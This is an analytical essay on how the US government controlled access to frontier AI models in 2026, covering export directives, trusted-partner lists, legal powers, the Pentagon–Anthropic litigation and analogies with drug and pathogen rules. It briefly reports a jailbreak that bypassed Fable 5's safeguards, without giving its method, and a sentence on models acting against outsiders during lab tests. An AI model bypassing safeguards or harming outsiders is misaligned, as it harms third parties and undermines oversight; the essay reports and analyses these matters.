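Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. Officials could examine the short list of organisations using Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 was for the general public and its safety depended on the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had bypassed. Choosing the customers for a very capable model can allow some use that officials would otherwise stop altogether.

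The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to recognise the Amazon technique, and it blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is told and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

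Anthropic also committed to giving government officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

The dispute had shown that developers and officials had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four questions:

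- How much can a user do with the jailbreak that existing tools, including weaker models, don't already allow?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the result into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find or obtain the technique?

Anthropic's evidence suggests that the Amazon technique would score very low on the first question. A scale like this would have given the two sides something specific to argue about, though it would not have set the score that justified a shutdown.

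GPT-5.6 followed a week later. A source told Axios on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI widened the preview to users worldwide and set the public release of all three versions for 9 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The restricted period lasted 13 days.

### Gold Eagle and the dispute over approval

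In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, the cybersecurity clearinghouse that Trump had ordered in June. The White House (2026) described it as a joint effort by the Treasury, CISA, the Defense Department and private companies. It collects reports of software flaws, checks them, decides which are most urgent and coordinates repairs. If two companies scan the same program with Mythos and find the same flaw, the clearinghouse can keep them from duplicating work. Officials confirmed that advanced closed models, including Mythos, would do some of the searching for flaws, according to The National CIO Review's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*.

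CNBC's report of 17 July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, described a much larger role for Gold Eagle. One unnamed person said the clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could have new models. A source also told CNBC that from then on the government would have to explicitly approve each partner for early releases, which left the future of Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt.

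No public document supports the claim about Gold Eagle. The White House announcement does not mention choosing customers, and the order, as the White House published it, limits the clearinghouse to finding and repairing flaws. It covers trusted partners in a separate section. Still, officials who coordinate the scanning need to know who has the best models, and they could easily gain a say in who gets them.

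A White House official, also unnamed, told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The statement is consistent with OpenAI's account, in which the government only gave feedback on names. But a company that fears an export directive may treat negative feedback as a refusal, and officials would know that.

The official's denial is harder to reconcile with Commerce Secretary Lutnick's post on lifting the controls. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5, however, was under a formal restriction that the Commerce Department had to lift. For GPT-5.6, the strongest evidence of approval is OpenAI's description of its first customers.

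Sacks, who had blamed Anthropic in June, now worried about restrictions on American companies. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, he called it "concerning" and warned that other countries would not follow American rules. CNBC reported that Kimi K3 had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. But AISI and CAISI found it still well behind in hacking, which was the reason for the restrictions.

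### The trusted-partner programme in the autumn

The administration kept its testing framework private, so companies that wanted early access had no public rules to consult. By September, a place on the trusted-partner list might have been "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, which also described widespread confusion about who qualified.

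Because of the secrecy, a bank that is not on the list can't tell whether it should improve its security, apply to a different office or wait. A small developer doesn't know whether it will have to submit its own customers for review. Stan reported that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework, so these companies had less chance than OpenAI or Anthropic to raise problems before the rules were final.

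Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information. Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress' critique, found in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. He listed basic uncertainties about which models it covered, who had seen it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

General releases continued with OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations. It is unclear how much of that decision was Anthropic's and how much was the government's, because they selected partners jointly and in private.

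### What the restrictions did to users and security

Fable 5 went offline three days after it went on sale and stayed offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic described it as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. They could still use the company's older models, so most of them lost only the new model's improvements. Businesses that had begun to build products on Fable 5 had a more serious problem, since they had no notice and no date for its return. Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether their AI tools needed controls based on users' nationality. For a multinational company, that could mean giving colleagues on the same project different software.

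Foreign organisations had particular reason to feel insecure about their access. The Glasswing expansion of 2 June had reached India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to The Free Press Journal. Ten days later, the directive barred their citizens from using Anthropic's newest models. The approval of 26 June covered only American organisations. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about restoring foreign partners' access to Mythos 5, so officials kept some influence.

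The effect on defenders is harder to estimate. The first Glasswing partners found over 10,000 serious flaws in about eight weeks, or roughly 2,500 every two weeks. Two weeks without the model probably left far fewer than that undiscovered, because the directive did not cover the earlier Mythos Preview, which partners could still use. Anthropic had also written that the main delay was now in checking, reporting and repairing flaws, so finding fewer for two weeks might hardly have changed the number repaired.

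It is equally hard to show that the restrictions prevented an attack. They did lead to a better classifier for Fable 5, although Anthropic maintains that the technique the classifier blocks was never dangerous. The limited release of GPT-5.6 gave about 20 organisations, and later some others, up to 13 days to look for flaws before the public release. That is enough time to fix some urgent flaws, but not to install the fixes in thousands of hospitals and small businesses.

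Approving customers also assumes that the danger comes from the person using the model. In the July incidents, however, the models acted against outsiders during tests by OpenAI and AISI. A government would have had little reason to keep either organisation off a list of trusted users.

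## The legal powers and their limits

No American statute gives officials a general power to approve an AI developer's customers. In 2026 officials relied on laws about exports and military supplies, and on requests with no legal force. If officials wanted to stop an American developer from selling Heron to Alder Creek, an American hospital, their chances would depend on which law they used.

| Power | What triggers it | What officials can order | Could it reach the sale to Alder Creek? |
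|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | A national security or foreign policy risk from an export | A licence before the developer exports an item or shares its technology with foreign nationals | Only if a foreign national would receive the technology |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | A need of national defence, including the protection of critical infrastructure | Priority for certain orders, allocation of supplies, disclosure of information | Yes, but mainly to speed up the sale |
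| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | A declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | A ban or conditions on dealings in which a foreigner has an interest | Not without a foreign interest |
| The government's power as a buyer | Its own needs, or a risk in its supply chain | Contract terms, or exclusion of a supplier from government work | No, unless the hospital uses Heron for government work |

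### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally publishes export rules that apply to everyone who sells a listed item. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter requiring it to get a licence for a particular export. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment, and that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

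A company may need an export licence even if nothing leaves the country. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Suppose BIS controls Heron's parameters and the developer wants to give Alder Creek a copy. The developer may need a licence if the hospital's technician is an Indian citizen on a temporary work visa, but not if the technician is a US citizen or permanent resident.

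Export law can stop sales to Americans in practice, even though it does not prohibit them. A wilful violation can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison, so a developer that cannot check its users' nationality will probably block all users, as Anthropic did in June.

The law is much weaker against open-weight models because the export rules generally exempt software that is already widely available, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. The Biden administration wrote a rule to control the parameters of some advanced models, but Trump's officials abandoned it in May 2025.

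### The Defense Production Act and emergency powers

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War and has to renew most of it periodically. It lets a president make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and fulfil them before other orders. It also lets the president demand information, a power Biden used in 2023 to make developers report their safety tests of the largest models.

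The Act is better suited to getting a product to a customer than to keeping it away from one. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, a president must find that it is scarce and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market. Computing capacity can be scarce, so the Act might have addressed the White House's reported worry in April that Anthropic had too little of it. But such a shortage would not justify refusing to serve Alder Creek because of its poor security.

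Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without the company's usage restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic might have had a defence, because Commerce's rules usually let a supplier reject an order if the buyer refuses its regular terms of sale. But Commerce can override that exception, and it is unclear whether limits on military use count as terms of sale.

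The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, covers property and transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. It can apply to a sale inside the United States if the seller is foreign. In 2024 the Commerce Department used rules based on the Act to stop Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling antivirus software to Americans. Officials could try something similar against a Chinese AI service, but an American developer's sale to an American hospital would normally fall outside the Act because it involves no foreign interest.

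The Act also bars controls on "informational materials", such as books and films. A developer could argue that this covers a model's answers, or even its parameters. Partly for this reason, Harvard Law Review calls the Act a weaker basis for the June directive than export law.

### The government as a buyer

Any federal agency can decline to buy a model or insist on particular contract terms. Two statutes let officials go further and exclude a supplier they consider a supply chain risk. One covers the Defense Department's national security systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, could cover all federal contracts, according to Lawfare. Both can also restrict the supplier's role as a subcontractor.

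This gives the government considerable influence over companies that work for it. A fighter jet maker may have to remove an excluded model from the software it builds for the Air Force. But the government's control over its own purchases does not extend to everything its suppliers buy, so the manufacturer could still use the same model to plan staff holidays. Hegseth's attempt in February to extend the Anthropic ban beyond defence work became one of the main issues in court.

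### Authority, reasons and a hearing

Officials can give a private company a binding order only if a statute or the Constitution authorises it. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills in wartime because Congress had not authorised it. Since 2024, judges have had to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. Executive Order 14409 can direct officials to work with a willing developer to select trusted partners, but it cannot give them the power to forbid other sales.

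The Administrative Procedure Act also usually requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and explain its final choice. A court can overturn a decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important problem or gave a reason that contradicts the evidence.

Congress exempted export control from almost all of this, including the Act's provisions on judicial review. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their statutory powers or violated the Constitution, but it generally cannot win by showing that they reasoned badly. Anthropic's evidence that older models could find the same software flaws would be powerful in an ordinary administrative case, but it might not be enough in a challenge to the June directive, which is an export control.

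The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process still applies. Before the government takes away someone's liberty or property, it must usually give notice and a chance to respond. Courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of better procedures against the government's needs. An emergency can justify acting before giving notice or a chance to respond. National security does not remove the duty altogether. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company ordered to give up its wind farm projects near a Navy site, should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it.

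A rejected customer has a harder case than the developer. If Alder Creek has a contract for Heron, it can argue that an order to cut off its access takes away property, but a customer that only hoped to buy probably has no property to lose.

The hospital might have a stronger case if officials publicly named it as a danger. In 1971 the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law that let officials post the names of supposed excessive drinkers without a hearing and barred shops from selling them alcohol. The combination of public disgrace and a legal restriction required due process. A published list of organisations that may not buy Heron would be rather similar. A private list of 30 approved buyers that omits Alder Creek would harm the hospital nearly as much in practice, but without the public disgrace that helped the Wisconsin plaintiff.

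### Whether a model is speech

US courts have applied the First Amendment to computer code. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a controlled export, and it told Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement of official permission before publication. The panel objected to officials' nearly unlimited discretion and the lack of adequate judicial review. The court then withdrew the ruling to hear the case again, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision.

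In 2000 another appeals court reached a firmer result, holding that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Under that ruling, the government could still regulate what the code does if it had an important reason and burdened no more speech than necessary. A third court applied similar reasoning in 2001 when it upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

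The best argument for protecting model weights as speech is that publishing them shares knowledge. Researchers study the weights, alter them and report what they learn, much as programmers did with encryption code. Few people can read weights, but few can read source code either, and the Constitution does not limit protection to works with a large audience. If weights are protected, requiring a licence to publish an open-weight model would raise the same concern about official discretion as Bernstein's case. Access to a hosted model can also involve speech, because users write questions and receive text, and Americans have a right to receive information.

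The opposing argument is that model weights do not explain anything to a reader. They are billions of numbers that a computer uses to perform tasks, including breaking into other computers. Officials who restrict Heron because it can attack hospitals are concerned with its effects, regardless of any opinions it might express. Selling access to that ability also looks more like providing a service than publishing a book.

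The encryption cases support some protection for publishing weights, but they do not prevent the government from controlling dangerous functions. A narrow rule that blocked Heron's automated attack tools would probably be easier to defend than a ban on the whole model, which would also stop people from using it to write letters or study history. Clear criteria and quick access to a judge would make the rule easier still to defend.

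### The June directive in court

The Commerce Department gave two legal grounds for its letter of 12 June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was its statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

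The directive was strongest where it covered employees who could handle the weights. Weights are plausibly "technology", and giving them to a foreign employee resembles handing over a blueprint. But ordinary users of Fable 5 never received the weights.

BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. Harvard Law Review adds that BIS does not treat a theoretical chance of obtaining technology as a release of that technology.

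Commerce would have some reasonable replies. A rival with access to a model's answers may eventually acquire part of its technology through distillation. Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the case for stopping all foreign access first and settling the technical dispute afterwards.

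These replies might justify blocking hacking advice or unusually heavy use, but not stopping a Canadian teacher from using Fable 5 to write a lesson plan. The military intelligence regulation is tied to particular countries, and Mayer Brown calls its use for a worldwide ban unprecedented. The statute on emerging technologies mentions notices to individual companies, but it applies to technologies that officials have identified through a process that includes public comment. The department would probably have had trouble defending the ban on ordinary remote use, but it had a better chance of defending its control over the weights.

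Anthropic would have had a weaker argument on due process than on the limits of export law. The letter contained no details of the danger, but officials could say that they had to act before criminals copied the bypass. They had also given the company some warning by raising their concerns beforehand, though not the evidence it needed to respond. Transformer cites an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

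The follow-up letter of 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the export licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic had never needed permission to serve an American customer whose users were all American. But few large organisations can guarantee that all their users are American, so the list of exemptions for foreign employees worked in practice as a list of approved customers.

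One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued over the directive on 23 June. It had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The brief shutdown therefore produced no ruling on whether remote access to a model is an export, and BIS could send a similar letter at any time.

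### When a request is a threat

Officials may ask a company to do something they could not order it to do. They may also criticise it in public and warn it about real dangers. A legal problem arises when the company reasonably understands that it will be punished for refusing.

The leading recent case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The association, a gun rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment, because an official cannot use threats against a private company to suppress someone else's speech.

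Courts look at the whole exchange, including four points that the justices discussed. They can be applied to the request in June that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6:

- **Wording and tone:** OpenAI described a request, but nobody has published what officials said.
- **Power to punish:** The two White House offices involved could not ban a model themselves. The Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's models only 13 days before Axios reported the request.
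- **How the company understood it:** OpenAI complied and said that this was the quickest route to a general launch.
- **Mention of consequences:** There is no public evidence that anyone mentioned a penalty.

An unstated threat can be enough for coercion, and the Anthropic dispute makes such a threat plausible here. Rozenshtein reports David Sacks's account that officials had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and turned to export law when the company refused. Still, a company may sincerely agree with a warning, and suspicious timing does not prove coercion.

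*Vullo* is also specific to speech, so OpenAI would have to show that access to its model was protected expression, or that officials were punishing its opinions. If it could not, its better argument would be that officials were using threats to obtain a restriction that no statute allowed. Even that claim might be hard to bring to court, because the Administrative Procedure Act usually requires a final decision with legal consequences, and an informal telephone call produces no such decision.

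A customer would also have to prove that officials had caused its exclusion. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, another 2024 case, social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove their posts. The Supreme Court ruled against them because they had not adequately connected the platforms' choices to that pressure. If OpenAI told Alder Creek that it had chosen its first customers for commercial reasons, the hospital would struggle to show that the government was responsible.

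Developers can also face pressure to take part without any single threat. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that a voluntary review may become a standard of care if most developers join, which would make staying out legally and commercially risky. Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, asks whether officials might use early access to extract concessions.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's customers

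The clearest judicial test of government pressure on an AI developer's customers came from a dispute over military contracts. Anthropic allowed the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to use Claude for many purposes, including offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to require "any lawful use" in AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that requirement, and it refused.

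On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that makes army boots from using Claude for payroll.

The formal designation that followed was much narrower. Justice Department lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, as the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports. But more than 100 businesses had already contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner had switched to a competing model for a contract with the FDA. If the measures stood, Anthropic feared losing between half and all of its Pentagon-related revenue, and several billion dollars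 in total in 2026.

The government had used two supply chain statutes, and Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that each supported a separate designation. The company therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in a federal trial court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier, but found that this did not entitle Hegseth to organise what she called a "secondary boycott", because the statute covered sensitive military systems and did not mention contractors' other business.

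The court also found unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment. The Pentagon's memorandum said the risk Anthropic posed had grown partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Citing *Vullo*, Lin rejected the idea that officials can avoid the First Amendment by targeting a speaker's business relationships. The government's other actions weakened its claim to fear sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a risk, and a senior official wrote on 4 March that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

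The due process ruling shows how a hearing before the designation could have cleared up a mistake by the Pentagon. The Pentagon warned in its memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access or alter a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government did not dispute this.

In April, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act after weighing the financial harm to one company against the dangers of interfering in military procurement during a conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it rejected Anthropic's challenge two to one, finding no constitutional violation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani 2026, *Federal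 court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

A serious argument for this result is that the military faces real uncertainty if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of an essential product (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Anthropic could not change a deployed model, but it could train the next one to refuse certain tasks. Testers might miss this, and a commander might then discover the refusal only in battle.

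However, the same uncertainty exists with every developer's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than the others. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that officials could simply have declined to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's words described a different type of threat. The California court's reasoning is more persuasive on the sweeping ban, but the Pentagon's decision to remove Claude from its own systems is easier to defend.

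On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had not given it the required notice and chance to respond (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear it. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and defense work, but neither court has approved a ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

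Anthropic had unusually good evidence in its California case because Trump and Hegseth announced their reasons on social media. If an official privately advised a developer to leave a hospital off a customer list, a judge would have far less evidence to consider.

### Proportionality and review in Europe

When the European Commission restricts a model under the AI Act, EU law requires the measure to be proportionate. The measure must be capable of achieving a legitimate aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose a burden out of proportion to its benefit. If only Heron's security functions are dangerous and the developer can reliably switch them off, an order to withdraw the whole model would probably go further than necessary.

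The Commission must justify its decision and normally let the developer respond before making it. The developer then has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it, which usually requires a strong argument and a risk of serious, irreparable harm. Judges tend to give the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions, but they can change the amount of a fine.

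A European hospital that lost access to Heron would have more trouble challenging an order addressed to the developer. It would generally have to show that the order affected it directly and set it apart from other customers, so losing access along with thousands of other users would not be enough.

A dispute like the Pentagon's could arise in Europe if a national defence ministry excluded a developer, because the AI Act does not cover military uses and national security remains the responsibility of each member state. The company would have to start in that country's courts, where its protection would depend partly on national law. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the dispute could not take this shape in Europe, but that is true only of the Commission, which has no army.

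## How to tell a standard from a choice of customers

An official can have clear legal authority and still pick customers badly, and a rule that no court would strike down can still favour one of them. Whatever its legal basis, six questions help to place a measure between a general standard and a decision about named buyers:

1. Does it treat every customer in the same position alike?
2. Could customers read it before anyone applied it to them?
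3. Does it depend on a risk that somebody has measured?
4. Can a rejected customer learn the reason and appeal?
5. Does it end on a set date unless somebody renews it?
6. Who applies it, the developer or an official?

A rule can be worded generally and still single out one customer. An official who wants only one hospital to have Heron can write a rule for any hospital with over 900 beds, a helipad and its own power station, knowing that only one qualifies. Asking how each condition relates to measured risk reveals the problem, because a helipad has nothing to do with how safely a hospital would use a hacking tool. Heron's score can justify checks on everyone who buys it, but treating customers differently can only be justified by facts about them, such as how quickly they install security updates.

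It is less obvious who should apply a rule. A developer has a reason to approve its biggest customers too easily, but an official can block a customer from using every developer's models at once.

A measure may do badly on some of these questions for a good reason. In the first days of an emergency, officials can't publish a rule in advance and may have to keep their evidence secret. An early expiry date and a quick appeal then matter more, because they limit the damage from a mistake.

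### Drugs that only certified pharmacies may sell

The United States already restricts who can handle some legal products, and its rules for risky drugs come close to a pure standard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2017), Congress let the FDA require a REMS in 2007, a plan that goes beyond the warnings on a drug's label. Under the strictest plans, only authorised doctors can prescribe the drug and only authorised pharmacies can dispense it.

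The FDA decides whether a drug needs such a programme and approves its terms, but the manufacturer drafts and runs it, according to the FDA's *Roles of Different Participants in REMS*. Caprelsa is a thyroid cancer drug that can dangerously disturb the heart's rhythm. No official selects the pharmacies that dispense it. Before a pharmacy can do so, an authorised pharmacist has to enrol it and agree to the programme's conditions, which include a system for verifying prescriptions, according to an FDA document.

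The statute, which CustomsMobile reproduces, does well on most of the six questions. Each restriction must match a specific serious risk listed on the drug's label. The FDA must publish the restriction within 30 days of imposing it and explain how it will reduce the risk. The restriction must not unduly burden patients, especially in rural areas, and any willing pharmacy in a "frontier area", meaning a thinly populated one, must have the chance to obtain certification. The statute is weaker on appeals. A manufacturer can take a dispute to a Drug Safety Oversight Board, but the statute sets out no similar route for a pharmacy that the manufacturer turns away.

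It also requires assessments after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year, but a programme continues until the FDA ends it. The programme for clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, probably went on too long. Because clozapine can cause a dangerous fall in white blood cells, prescribers, pharmacies and patients all had to enrol, and pharmacists had to verify a blood count before dispensing it. Patients could use only pharmacies that had chosen to take part, according to *Changes to clozapine dispensing; REMS to be eliminated* (2025) by the pharmacists' association NCPA.

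*FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reported that the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 against the programme's main requirements in November 2024. The FDA (2025) ended the programme in June 2025, after studies covering 20 years of data. The drug was as dangerous as before, but doctors had learned to watch for the problem, and patients told the agency that the programme could keep them from treatment. An AI rule could go out of date much faster, since freely available models catch up with restricted ones within months.

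Good criteria don't help if the system that applies them breaks down. Isotretinoin, an acne drug, causes severe birth defects, and its manufacturers run a REMS called iPLEDGE to prevent pregnancies during treatment. When they moved it to a new website on 13 December 2021, the site crashed repeatedly, locking out doctors and patients, and callers waited hours for help, as The Hospitalist reported. Dermatologists had warned the programme's sponsors in October, according to the American Academy of Dermatology's *Advocating for you*, but patients who met every condition still got their treatment late. The FDA urged the manufacturers to propose a solution and offered to relax some requirements temporarily, according to NABP, the association of state pharmacy boards. Neither the companies nor the agency had to take full responsibility, which is a risk whenever a seller applies a government's rule.

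Sellers can also misuse a safety rule. A company that wants to make a cheaper generic drug needs samples of the original to prove that its copy is equivalent, and some brand manufacturers refused to sell them, citing safety programmes that restrict the drug's distribution. The law already prohibited manufacturers from using these programmes to block generic competitors, but in 2019 Congress had to give generic companies a way to sue for samples. An AI developer could similarly use a customer check to keep its model from a competitor, or from a researcher who publishes unflattering test results.

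### Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

In 2002, after someone had posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, Congress chose tighter control for laboratories that keep anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and other listed agents. *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002), a rule in the Federal Register, requires these laboratories to register with the government, name a responsible official, write safety and security plans, train staff, keep records and accept inspections. The Justice Department screens the people who will have access to the agents.

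Each registration is strictly an access decision, because an official decides whether a named laboratory may hold a dangerous organism. But officials apply the same published criteria to every laboratory. The law bars some people outright, including fugitives and anyone with a serious criminal conviction. Officials can also refuse an applicant whom an intelligence agency reasonably suspects of involvement in terrorism, and they can consider secret evidence during an appeal.

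A laboratory has 30 days to appeal a refusal, and a person who loses access has 180 days, according to CustomsMobile's *Administrative review*. The health secretary's ruling is the government's final decision, so the applicant can go to court after it. Registration lasts at most three years, after which the laboratory must apply again.

The early complaints were about delay. The Justice Department had not finished its checks by November 2003, so officials had to issue provisional registrations to let laboratories keep working, according to a later notice republished by vLex. An AI programme with thousands of applicants could easily face similar delays.

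Approval also did not guarantee good conduct. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that a registered Army laboratory in Utah had for years been sending out live anthrax that its staff believed they had killed. Nearly 200 laboratories had received some. A background check on a customer is therefore not enough without some way to see what the customer does afterwards.

### The case for officials choosing

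Intelligence agencies sometimes know things about particular organisations that no general rule could include. They may have a warning like the one about criminals in Alder Creek's network, or know that a foreign intelligence service has entered one water company's network, which is a reason to give that company Heron first without announcing why. Such knowledge justifies adding or removing a few names, but not leaving the whole list to private judgement. The use of secret evidence in pathogen appeals shows that a general system can allow for these exceptions.

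Officials can also compare every developer's customers. If three companies have each recruited banks and none has recruited a water company, only the government is likely to notice. Developers have a commercial bias towards large customers. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* noted that the companies' own lists had often included major enterprise customers, and PBS News' *Trump signs executive order* described the first Mythos partners as organisations such as big technology companies and banks. Trump's order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as intended beneficiaries, but these are less valuable to developers as customers.

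The bias may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic's second group of partners included power, water and healthcare organisations, and a company that makes software for thousands of hospitals can protect more patients than any single hospital can. A published rule could correct the bias by reserving a share of early places for small operators.

More broadly, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has warned against overregulation and urged officials and companies to collaborate more deeply to counter China and secure critical infrastructure (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). If officials and developers already trust each other, they can agree on 20 recipients in an afternoon, whereas a formal rule might take months. Speed was a fair excuse in June but a weaker one in the autumn, because officials had by then had time to write criteria.

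The value of a head start depends on what the recipients can do with it. One expert in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* warned that the government cannot simply enable early access and hope that organisations will patch faster. Suppose Heron finds 200 flaws in Alder Creek's systems and the hospital's one technician can repair five a week. The technician would need 40 weeks to repair them all, and could repair only nine or ten during a 13-day head start. Officials who want to protect small hospitals should probably give early access to the hospitals' software suppliers, and give the hospitals money or technicians.

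### The case against

People with very different politics make this case. Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* that policymakers should avoid arrangements that privilege selected firms. The left-leaning Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model while letting a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family has invested, release its own.

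There is no public evidence that anyone has done this. Supporters of official selection can fairly reply that presidents could abuse almost any power, including their power over contracts and exports. But a losing bidder for a government contract can usually find out who won and file a protest, while a hospital left off a secret list of partners may never learn the list exists.

When there are no criteria for selection, companies lobby to be selected. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the law firm A&O Shearman told companies to approach the agencies "proactively" and position themselves for selection. That is sensible advice, and a company does nothing wrong by following it. But a large bank has staff in Washington who can do this, while Alder Creek has only one technician, who has other duties. A published list of conditions would let both spend that effort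 on security.

Choosing a developer's customers also gives officials leverage over what companies say and do. A company that hopes for early access to the next model has a reason not to criticise the administration, even if nobody threatens it. The risk grows if the same people influence both the tests and the choice of customers, because an official who controls both could present a favour to one customer as a test result. This is one reason to worry that the Commerce Department's testing staff report informally to a White House office, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes.

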